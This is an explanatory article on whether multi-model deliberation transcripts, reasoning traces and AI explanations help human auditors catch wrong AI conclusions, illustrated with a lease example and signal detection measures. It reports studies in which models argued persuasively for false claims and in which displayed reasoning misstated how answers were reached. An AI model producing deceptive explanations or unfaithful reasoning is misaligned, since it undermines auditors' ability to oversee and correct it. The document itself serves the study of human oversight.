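# Do multi-model deliberation transcripts help people audit AI conclusions?

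## What is a deliberation transcript, and how would we know that it helps an auditor?

A deliberation transcript is the written record of an exchange about a question between two or more AI models, or between copies of one model. The models may defend opposing answers, or each may give its own answer and comment on the others. Most systems then give a verdict, meaning the conclusion without the arguments for and against it. The auditor is the person who has to decide whether that verdict is right, such as a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis, a programmer looking at a proposed fix, or a tenant who asked about a lease. An auditor might read the transcript, among other things, before deciding.

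AI safety researchers have studied debate between models since 2018, largely in the hope that people could judge arguments about questions they could not answer alone. More recently, software makers have begun to offer tools that put one question to several models at once. Both efforts are based on the assumption that people judge better when they watch models disagree or check each other than when they see only an answer. That assumption may be false, because an argument can make a false conclusion easier to believe as well as a true one. Readers who feel reassured cannot tell from that feeling whether the conclusion is true.

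### Three forms of transcript

All the examples use the same invented question. A lease requires thirty days' notice. The landlord receives the tenant's letter on 3 March, and under clause 9, the count starts the day after receipt. When does the notice period end? Day one is 4 March, so day thirty is 2 April. Someone who overlooks clause 9 and counts 3 March as day one would get 1 April.

In an assigned-side debate, whoever sets up the exchange tells each model which answer to defend. One model, assigned 1 April, writes that the letter arrived on 3 March and that thirty days counted from that date run out on 1 April. Its opponent, assigned 2 April, quotes clause 9. The first model wrongly replies that clause 9 covers only rent reminders, and the opponent quotes the clause in full. The auditor reads both cases and picks a date, so the debate needs no verdict. Because the first model was assigned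 its answer, its argument for 1 April is not evidence that it would have given that date if simply asked.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes typical instructions for the judge of such a debate, which in that paper is another language model. The judge learns which debater argues for which answer and has to choose the answer more likely to be correct. Software compares every quotation with the source text and labels it verified if the words match exactly and unverified otherwise. For the lease, a verified label would confirm that clause 9 contains the quoted words, but the judge would still have to work out whether the clause applies to this letter.

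In a council, several models give their own answers, comment on each other's and usually produce a joint answer. Suppose two models answer 1 April and a third answers 2 April. In the next round, the third model cites clause 9, and one of the others switches to 2 April. The remaining model responds that ordinary practice counts the day of delivery, and the model that switched goes back to 1 April. The council answers 1 April by two votes to one. That answer is wrong, but an auditor who reads the transcript will find the clause that refutes it.

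The prompts in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) set up an exchange of this kind. Each model first solves the problem independently, then reads the other responses over two further rounds. The prompts tell it not to change its answer just because others disagree, and to declare and explain any change of position. LLM Council, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put online in November 2025, is similar. According to his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the program sends a query to several models, asks them to "review and rank each other's work", and has a "Chairman" model write the final response.

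In the third form, several models answer separately, without any conversation, and a final model merges their answers. For the lease, the final model might write that the notice period ends on 1 April, that most of the models agree, and that one puts the date a day later because it counts differently. Everything in that summary is accurate except the 1 April date, but it omits clause 9, so a decisive objection looks like a mere difference in how the models habitually count.

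OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, released a commercial tool of this third type, Fusion, on 13 June 2026. OpenRouter's *Fusion* page describes the process as "a small multi-model deliberation". A panel of models answers in parallel, with web search on, and a judge model sorts the responses into consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots before it writes the final answer. According to OpenRouter's technical documentation, the analysing model treats whatever all or most of the panel agree on as "higher-confidence consensus". A developer who calls Fusion as a tool gets back the analysis and the panel's raw responses, but these go to another model, which writes the answer. How much of the disagreement a human reader sees depends on what that last model keeps and what the developer displays. *Beyond One Model* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source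 project with a rival product, objects that a hosted model name of this sort hides most of the panel, the judge and the trace.

Microsoft sells a feature called Council inside Researcher, its report-writing agent. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the two agree and diverge. Neither report-writer replies to the other, so despite its name, the feature is closer to the merged form than to a council in the sense used here. It does give the auditor more to work with than a merged answer would, because the reader keeps both full reports, according to Microsoft's help pages. Microsoft also promises there that users can choose between the outputs "with higher confidence", which is a claim about how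 users will feel.

### How a transcript could help or harm

An auditor either accepts or flags each conclusion, where flagging means rejecting it or sending it for further checking. The auditor can make two mistakes: accepting a wrong conclusion or flagging a right one.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it has overrelied, even if the programmer felt uneasy about the code. The paper lists automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, as one cause. Overreliance can also occur without that bias, as when a reader who knows no chemistry accepts a wrong answer about a reaction because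 nothing on the page reveals the mistake. The opposite failure, flagging correct conclusions, is also harmful because the auditor wastes time rechecking sound work or throws it out.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often introduce an AI system because they expect it to decide better than human experts, then appoint those same fallible humans to supervise it. An auditor who could easily produce the right answer would have little need for the system. Auditors therefore need help beyond their own ability to solve the problem, and a transcript is one possible source.

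A transcript can help by giving the auditor something smaller to check than the original problem. The role prompts in *The Confident Liar* (2026) for a model that criticises another model's work show how this might happen. Under the mathematics prompt, the critic must check every step, identify the first incorrect one and supply an alternative derivation from that point. The auditor can then concentrate on one disputed step instead of going through twelve. Under the prompt for factual questions, the critic must argue for the best-supported alternative answer and cite passages that the first model overlooked or misread. This gives the auditor a counterargument they might not have thought of and a place in the source to look. In the lease example, "see clause 9" is more useful to the auditor than a general argument about how landlords count days.

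In the prompt for factual questions, the critic must question the evidence and argue for another answer whether or not the first answer is correct. Under instructions like these, every conclusion gets an objection, so an auditor who flags every conclusion that was criticized will flag all of them. Only the content of the objections can distinguish correct conclusions from incorrect ones, and the auditor has to be able to assess it.

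Transcripts can also make auditing harder, most obviously because they are long. Three models over three rounds produce nine contributions, and the one sentence that matters may be in the sixth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out the conditions for effective human oversight, lists badly designed interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention among the reasons people miss the cues they need. Fluency is another danger, because a transcript gives the auditor more polished text to read. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that current models default to a confident, fluent style, which people can mistake for reliability.

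A danger more specific to deliberation is that it can look like careful checking when it isn't. An auditor who reads models challenging each other, conceding points and agreeing on an answer may conclude that the checking is finished. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers are themselves language models, sets out two rival predictions about the effect of this apparent rigour. One is that a convincing trace makes errors harder to tell from sound work. The other is that each additional step gives the overseer one more thing to doubt, so it becomes more suspicious of everything and starts to reject correct work. The study also suggests a simpler reason for the suspicion, that the overseer may be unable to tell which option a piece of evidence describes. Human readers of a transcript with several speakers could easily have the same trouble, so the transcript might make them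 too suspicious rather than too trusting.

Auditors are poor judges of which of these things has happened. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. When participants missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. The study did not test transcripts, but it gives good reason to distrust auditors' questionnaire answers about whether a transcript was useful.

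Evaluations of deliberation tools nevertheless tend to rely on questionnaires. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes an interface in which a person discusses a topic with two models while a third moderates and a fourth keeps a running list of agreements and open questions. All 12 users surveyed agreed that the system was easy to use and helped them consider multiple perspectives. The suggested topics were matters of policy, such as whether students should use AI in schoolwork, so there were no wrong conclusions to catch. The survey is therefore respectable evidence that people like the interface, but it provides no evidence about whether the interface helps them audit AI conclusions.

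### Measuring whether the auditor catches errors

Two rates measure an auditor's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of wrong conclusions that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct conclusions that the auditor flags. Both are needed, because an auditor could achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this type, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the theory to score people who check an AI assistant's work. It yields two numbers:

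d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well the auditor tells wrong conclusions from right ones, regardless of how readily the auditor flags in general. The second, c, measures the criterion, which is how much suspicion the auditor needs before flagging. An auditor with a higher c flags fewer conclusions, both wrong and right.

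The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. Formally, z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and methods of calculation.

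The formulas assume that every conclusion arouses some degree of suspicion in the auditor, and that wrong conclusions usually arouse more than right ones. They also assume that the levels of suspicion for the two groups form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The auditor flags conclusions above a certain level of suspicion, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A transcript that exposes errors increases d′, while one that merely reassures the auditor raises c and leaves d′ unchanged.

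Suppose an AI system produces 100 conclusions, of which 20 are wrong. Without a transcript, the auditor flags 10 of the wrong conclusions and 16 of the right ones. The detection rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is 0.84 and c is 0.42. The auditor has judged 74 conclusions correctly, by flagging 10 wrong ones and accepting 64 right ones.

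With a transcript, the same auditor flags 6 of the wrong conclusions and 7 of the right ones. Accuracy rises to 79%, from 6 correct flags and 73 correct acceptances, which on its own would suggest that the transcript helped. But the detection rate has fallen to 30% and the false-alarm rate to 8.75%. The corresponding z values are −0.52 and −1.36, so d′ is 0.83, practically unchanged, while c has more than doubled to 0.94. The auditor is no better at telling wrong conclusions from right ones but is much less willing to flag any, and now misses 14 errors instead of 10.

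Accuracy rose because right conclusions outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so an auditor who becomes more willing to accept conclusions in general will score higher. The acceptance baseline is the score an auditor would get by accepting every conclusion unread, and it always equals the system's accuracy. Here it is 80%, slightly higher than the score of the auditor who read the transcript.

Suppose a second invented transcript leads the auditor to flag 14 of the wrong conclusions, with false alarms still at 16. The auditor's discernment has improved, but their accuracy is one point lower than with the transcript that only reassured them.

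| | Wrong conclusions flagged (of 20) | Right conclusions flagged (of 80) | Errors missed | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transcript | 10 | 16 | 10 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Reassuring transcript | 6 | 7 | 14 | 79% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Revealing transcript | 14 | 16 | 6 | 78% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | – | – |

A higher criterion can be beneficial. With the reassuring transcript, the auditor raised 9 fewer false alarms but missed 4 more errors, which is a net improvement if a missed error is less than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well hold for film recommendations. For drug doses, where a missed error might be a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary second look, the extra missed errors would far outweigh the avoided false alarms. Even when the change is an improvement, the transcript has only made the auditor flag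 less often, and a one-line instruction could have done the same without anybody reading a debate.

The share of wrong conclusions in the test matters as much as the costs. If half of the 100 conclusions are wrong, and the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates in each condition are the same as before, accuracy is 65% without the transcript and about 61% with the reassuring one. The change in behaviour that raised accuracy by five points in the earlier example now lowers it by four, although d′ and c in each condition are unchanged. Two studies of the same transcript could therefore report opposite effects on accuracy and both be correct.

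Benk and Miller (2026) found a pattern of this general kind in real people. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, they asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, in puzzles full of misleading cues. One group worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A further group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 without AI, 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, it stayed close to the 1.16 baseline. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion shifted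 just as much.

This is good evidence that accuracy can hide a change in how people decide, with two caveats. A "hit" in that experiment meant spotting a theme that was there, so the lower criterion shows that people were more ready to report themes, not more ready to accept the AI's mistakes. Each person also completed only ten test puzzles, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in d′.

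Definitions vary from study to study, which can reverse the meaning of a result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Defining hits and false alarms by acceptance rather than flagging leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A high c in that study therefore means reluctance to accept advice, whereas in the lease example it would mean reluctance to flag it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the worked example, it rises from 13.5% (10 of 74 accepted answers) to 16% (14 of 87) with the reassuring transcript. Like accuracy, false trust depends on how often the system errs.

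The formulas break down for an auditor who flags nothing, because z(0) is infinitely negative. One common repair, used in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery and perception, adds half a case to the empty cell. But half a case is a much larger share of 20 wrong conclusions than of 80 correct ones, so the repair would give an auditor who accepted all 100 unread a d′ of roughly 0.5. Small samples also make the results imprecise. Catching 10 errors out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%, so a single auditor with 20 wrong conclusions cannot settle whether a transcript helps. Researchers need many auditors or many errors, and they should report the raw counts beside d′ and c.

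### What a fair test compares

Whether a transcript helps depends on what the auditor would have had in its place, and a fair test includes four comparisons.

One group should answer the question without seeing any AI output, and the researchers should count a flag wherever a person's answer differs from the system's. This shows how many of the errors people could have caught on their own. If they could have caught nearly all of them, the researchers learn little about transcripts, since the readers may have solved the problems themselves and skipped the arguments. Palod and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems.

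A second group should see only the verdict. Knowing the machine's conclusion can make a reader more likely to agree with it, and comparing the transcript with no aid would mix that influence with the effect of the arguments. Comparing the verdict alone with the verdict plus the transcript isolates what the transcript adds. When a debate comes without a verdict, researchers need to test it both with and without one.

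A third group should see one model's explanation, ideally about as long as the transcript. Without this group, a benefit of reading any reasons at all could be mistaken for a benefit of deliberation. Palod and colleagues showed some participants a case for the AI's answer and others a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against the answer together. A single model wrote both. The two-sided explanation is the stricter comparison because it includes objections without using a second model. If it helps auditors as much as a transcript does, the benefit comes from the counterarguments, and the extra models are unnecessary. Debate experiments often use a different comparison called consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, which is usually set to be wrong half the time. This is a weaker comparison because readers see a one-sided case that is as likely to mislead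 as to inform.

The last comparison, the acceptance baseline, needs no participants, and any claim about accuracy should appear next to it. Peh and colleagues face the same difficulty in testing job candidates who may use AI, because a person with no relevant skill can paste in the assistant's answer and score well. They call the success rate of that strategy the "AI floor" and insist on measuring it with the strongest low-effort strategy available, which may not be the simplest. For transcripts, the simplest is to accept every conclusion. A stronger one may be to look only at the final votes and flag a conclusion only when the models still disagree. An auditor who reads the whole transcript should be able to beat both.

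The baseline also affects how researchers choose their questions. Palod and colleagues note that if the system is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well in every condition, so the conditions look equally good. They therefore showed each participant four correct and four incorrect answers, which put the acceptance baseline at 50%, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement so that people had a reason to read. This design is less realistic. Participants who see errors in half the answers may grow warier than they would with a product that errs once in fifty, so their criterion in the experiment may not predict their criterion at work. Their d′ is more likely to carry over, provided that they read as closely when errors are rare.

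## Does a model's own reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

In the simplest kind of record, one model gives an answer and its reasons, and the auditor reads both. Researchers have tested such explanations for much longer than they have tested exchanges between models. Their most consistent finding is that people who read the reasons accept more answers, including wrong ones.

### Explanations make people agree more

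By 2020, many papers had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and that people would have done even better by accepting every recommendation. In one experiment, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87%. An explanation that only made people more likely to accept the AI's answers would have produced the same improvement.

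Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw its recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Both groups did better than they would have by accepting every recommendation, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy.

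Although the totals were similar, explaining the recommended answer for beer reviews and logic questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. Explaining the two most likely answers instead of one, an earlier method similar to the two-sided explanation, did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

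Language models write explanations that are far more fluent than highlighted words, but these explanations also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an AI answer, sometimes accompanied by an explanation, links to sources, or both. When the AI was right, an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%.

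For flagging, the explanation raised c from 0.61 to 0.86 and d′ from −0.33 to −0.17. A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Links without an explanation worked better. People accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and d′ rose to 0.15, although they opened a link only about 28% of the time.

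Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions from candidates' ratings. In the second half of the experiment, participants had a good reason to overrule the AI because they could see a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three ratings, and knew that the AI could not. Each participant decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. People who saw only the recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of these final decisions, compared with 81–82% for people who also read the AI's reasoning. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw only the recommendation, 16.2 points for those who also read brief reasoning, and 15.0 points for those who also read long reasoning.

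The long version contained three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation, and the brief version contained one, but both produced almost the same level of agreement. If this holds more widely, a transcript's length may matter less than whether it contains any plausible reasoning.

### When people cannot solve the problem themselves

When people become more likely to agree with a model's answers, right or wrong, this can hide a real improvement in how well they tell the two apart. A May 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues makes it possible to separate these effects. It assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five conditions, and each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to hard exam problems.

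All participants saw the problem and an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model whose raw reasoning is available. One group saw nothing else. A second group also read R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third read another model's summary of that trace. The last two groups read explanations that a different DeepSeek model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanations were one-sided, with arguments only for the answer, and the fifth group's were two-sided, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

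Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. False trust should equal 100% minus precision, but the paper's tables differ from each other by up to about a point. The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from precision and recall, because right and wrong answers were equally common:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1/precision − 1)

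For the reasoning trace, this gives 0.760 × (1/0.579 − 1), or about 55%. The last three columns of the table come from this calculation and the formulas for d′ and c.

| What people saw with the answer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
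| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Full reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether they read the model's reasoning trace or a two-sided explanation, and much better with either than with the answer alone. But people who read the trace became more willing to accept answers in general, while those who read the two-sided explanation stayed as cautious as those who saw only the answer. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

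By the paper's own direct count, people who read the summary accepted more right answers than with the answer alone (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). This contradicts the paper's description of the two-sided explanation as the only condition in which people did both.

The paper's statistical tests all compare another condition with the two-sided explanation, so none of them tests whether the trace beats the answer alone. The two-sided explanation did beat the answer alone on accuracy (p = 0.032, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). But a simpler comparison of the same percentages gives a difference of 7.3 points with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The tests found no significant difference between the two-sided explanation and the trace in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in wrong answers accepted (p = 0.139). The firmest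 result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017).

The experiment had about 100 wrong answers per condition, too few to settle whether the two-sided explanation works better than the trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 47% in the share of wrong answers that people accepted, it would need at least 190 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers. The two-sided explanation also had no obvious advantage over the trace on problems that participants said they could not solve. Accuracy on those problems was 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone.

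An auditor who fears missed errors far more than false alarms still has some reason to prefer the two-sided explanation, since it matched the trace for sensitivity but left people less ready to accept answers. Even with it, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. One possible reason is that the prompt required objections to every answer, correct or not. In one of the paper's examples, R1 evaluated an integral correctly, and the objections were that someone might mistake the function for an odd one or forget a factor of one half. R1 had made neither mistake, but a reader who could not do the integral could not have known that.

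Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than any other aid, although they accepted wrong answers most often when they had it. They rated the full trace helpful in only 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). These figures imply that 56% of the answers with "unhelpful" traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with "helpful" ones. Confused or unreadable traces may therefore have served as a mild warning, which a tidy summary would remove.

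*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found that people rated reasoning in separate, cross-referenced steps as more useful than ordinary reasoning but judged answers no more accurately with it.

### Which flaws people notice

Reading a model's reasoning can improve sensitivity only if the reader notices something wrong with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice by inserting them on purpose. Each of the 800 participants saw one case: a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its moral verdict. The reasoning was either clean or contained a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The experiment shows which of these flaws people miss, but it cannot establish whether seeing the reasoning helps, because every participant saw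 both the reasoning and the verdict.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases without one. If we use that as the false-alarm rate, d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished cases with errors from those without, is about 0.75 for omissions and about 1.5 for the other two error types.

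Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. Park and colleagues add that people routinely leave obvious premises unstated in ordinary argument, so readers may fill a gap without asking whether the missing premise is true. Some participants may also have noticed a gap and thought it too trivial to report.

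In the lease example, an explanation that counts thirty days from 3 March and arrives at 1 April omits clause 9 but contains no contradictions or invented facts. An auditor who has not read the lease will find little in it to object to. Contradictions are easier for an auditor to use. In one explanation from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were more accurate when the explanation for a wrong answer contained this kind of inconsistency.

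AI models have the same difficulty with omissions. Park and colleagues asked six of them to look for the inserted flaws, and all six found omissions the hardest. A model checker caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error to look for. The false alarm rate on clean reasoning was 20% with both prompts. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Nobody has yet tried equivalent prompts on the human readers. It would be worth doing, since omissions were also the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning.

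### Agreement with the answer

Participants in the same experiment also rated, on seven-point scales, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82. The researchers also varied the verdicts, so that half matched the label in the moral benchmark the cases came from and half contradicted it. This helps test whether agreement produces trust, which the correlation alone would not show.

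People trusted flawed reasoning with a verdict that matched the label more than clean reasoning with a verdict that contradicted it. When the verdict matched, average trust was 3.10 for reasoning with an outright contradiction and 3.72 for reasoning with an omission. Average trust was 1.97 when the reasoning was clean but the verdict contradicted the label.

People reported more omissions when the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, 48% against 31%. But they also reported errors in 27% of clean cases, up from 4%, so much of the increase looks like general suspicion rather than more critical reading. The comparison is rough, because each group had only about 100 people and the labels record the annotators' opinions on moral questions. Someone who rejects a verdict might reasonably say that its reasoning must contain an error somewhere.

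The result matters most for auditors who have already formed an opinion. A doctor who expects a certain diagnosis may overlook a gap in the reasoning that supports it. An auditor who has no idea of the answer doesn't have this bias, but no answer will surprise them into checking more carefully.

People also reported errors more often when the reasoning sounded tentative. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. The error-reporting figures combine clean and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people report fewer errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean.

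### Explanations for false claims

The flaws in that experiment were small edits to otherwise sound reasoning. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that argued for a falsehood from beginning to end. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false statements and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones, and kept the best results. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

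This design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the verdict alone. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not significantly protect people. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

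Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance and the limits of the rating scale may explain some of the difference. A person who already rates a true headline 4.5 can move only half a point towards the truth, but three and a half points away from it. The trivia materials also contain at least one mistake. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive. This error does not affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

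Deceptive explanations were less convincing for false headlines when their reasons, even if true, would not have established the conclusion. For example, in "Thirty days is the usual notice period, so this one ends on 1 April", the first half may well be true, but it does not establish the date. Readers can see this kind of fault in the text itself, as they can with contradictions. They have much less protection against a false premise that would prove the conclusion if it were true, unless they can look it up.

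An assigned-side debate produces deceptive explanations by design, because one model has to make the best case it can for the wrong answer. The results for deceptive explanations therefore indicate how that model's argument might affect a reader who saw it without the other model's reply.

### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

A reasoning trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though readers tend to treat it as one. A language model generates both the trace and the answer piece by piece, through numerical calculations. The trace can influence the answer, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, and models often do better on hard problems when they write out their working. But the trace doesn't have to describe the calculations that determined the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim,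 Shin and Hong, 2026) cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent the factors that determined its prediction.

Readers often do not see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead. Other explanations are written after the answer, sometimes by a different model, as in two of the study's conditions. Participants' ratings suggest that readers cannot tell a model's own reasoning from an explanation written afterwards. The explanation they found most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer came from a model that had not produced the answer, and they found R1's own trace least helpful.

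How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses the reasoning. Suppose a model arrives at 2 April by a lucky guess and then writes that clause 9 starts the count on 4 March. That explanation misstates how the model got its answer, but the argument is sound, and an auditor with the lease can confirm every step. An auditor who cannot check the argument may instead infer that the answer is probably right because the model seems to have worked carefully. That inference is unsupported if the model never did the work.

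It is also risky to assume that an answer is wrong because the reasoning behind it contains an error. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose relation between whether a reasoning trace is correct and whether its answer is correct, so an auditor who flags every conclusion with a faulty step behind it will flag some correct ones.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study with AI overseers, offers an extreme case because its traces came from fixed templates, with no reasoning behind them. Some traces included a false claim that the requirement violated by the recommendation had been double-checked. In one, the claim was that a restaurant met the user's budget when it did not. The overseers still caught at least 99% of the errors, using a customer review on the screen that exposed each one. But more detailed traces made some overseers reject more of the correct recommendations, and in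 the worst case false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. People may well react differently. Those in the experiment by Palod and colleagues became more accepting when they read a trace, but they also had no customer review to consult, only a hard problem, an answer and any text that came with it.

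## Does criticism from a second model help people find errors?

A model's explanation of its own answer nearly always supports that answer. A critic is a model that reads another model's work and lists the faults in it. When a person checks that list, the process is closer to auditing than anything else in a deliberation transcript.

A good criticism points the auditor to a specific place and gives a reason they can test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes one that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote about a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The criticism traced the input (35, 21) and showed that the function reached (14, 21) and then repeated those numbers. It also proposed a change to the faulty line, and with that change the function returned the right answer, 7. A programmer can check all of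 this by running the code.

Someone choosing between two complete answers may not know where to start checking, and may pick the better-written one. But critics also report faults that don't exist, so a fair test has to count those as well as the real ones.

### Criticism of summaries and code

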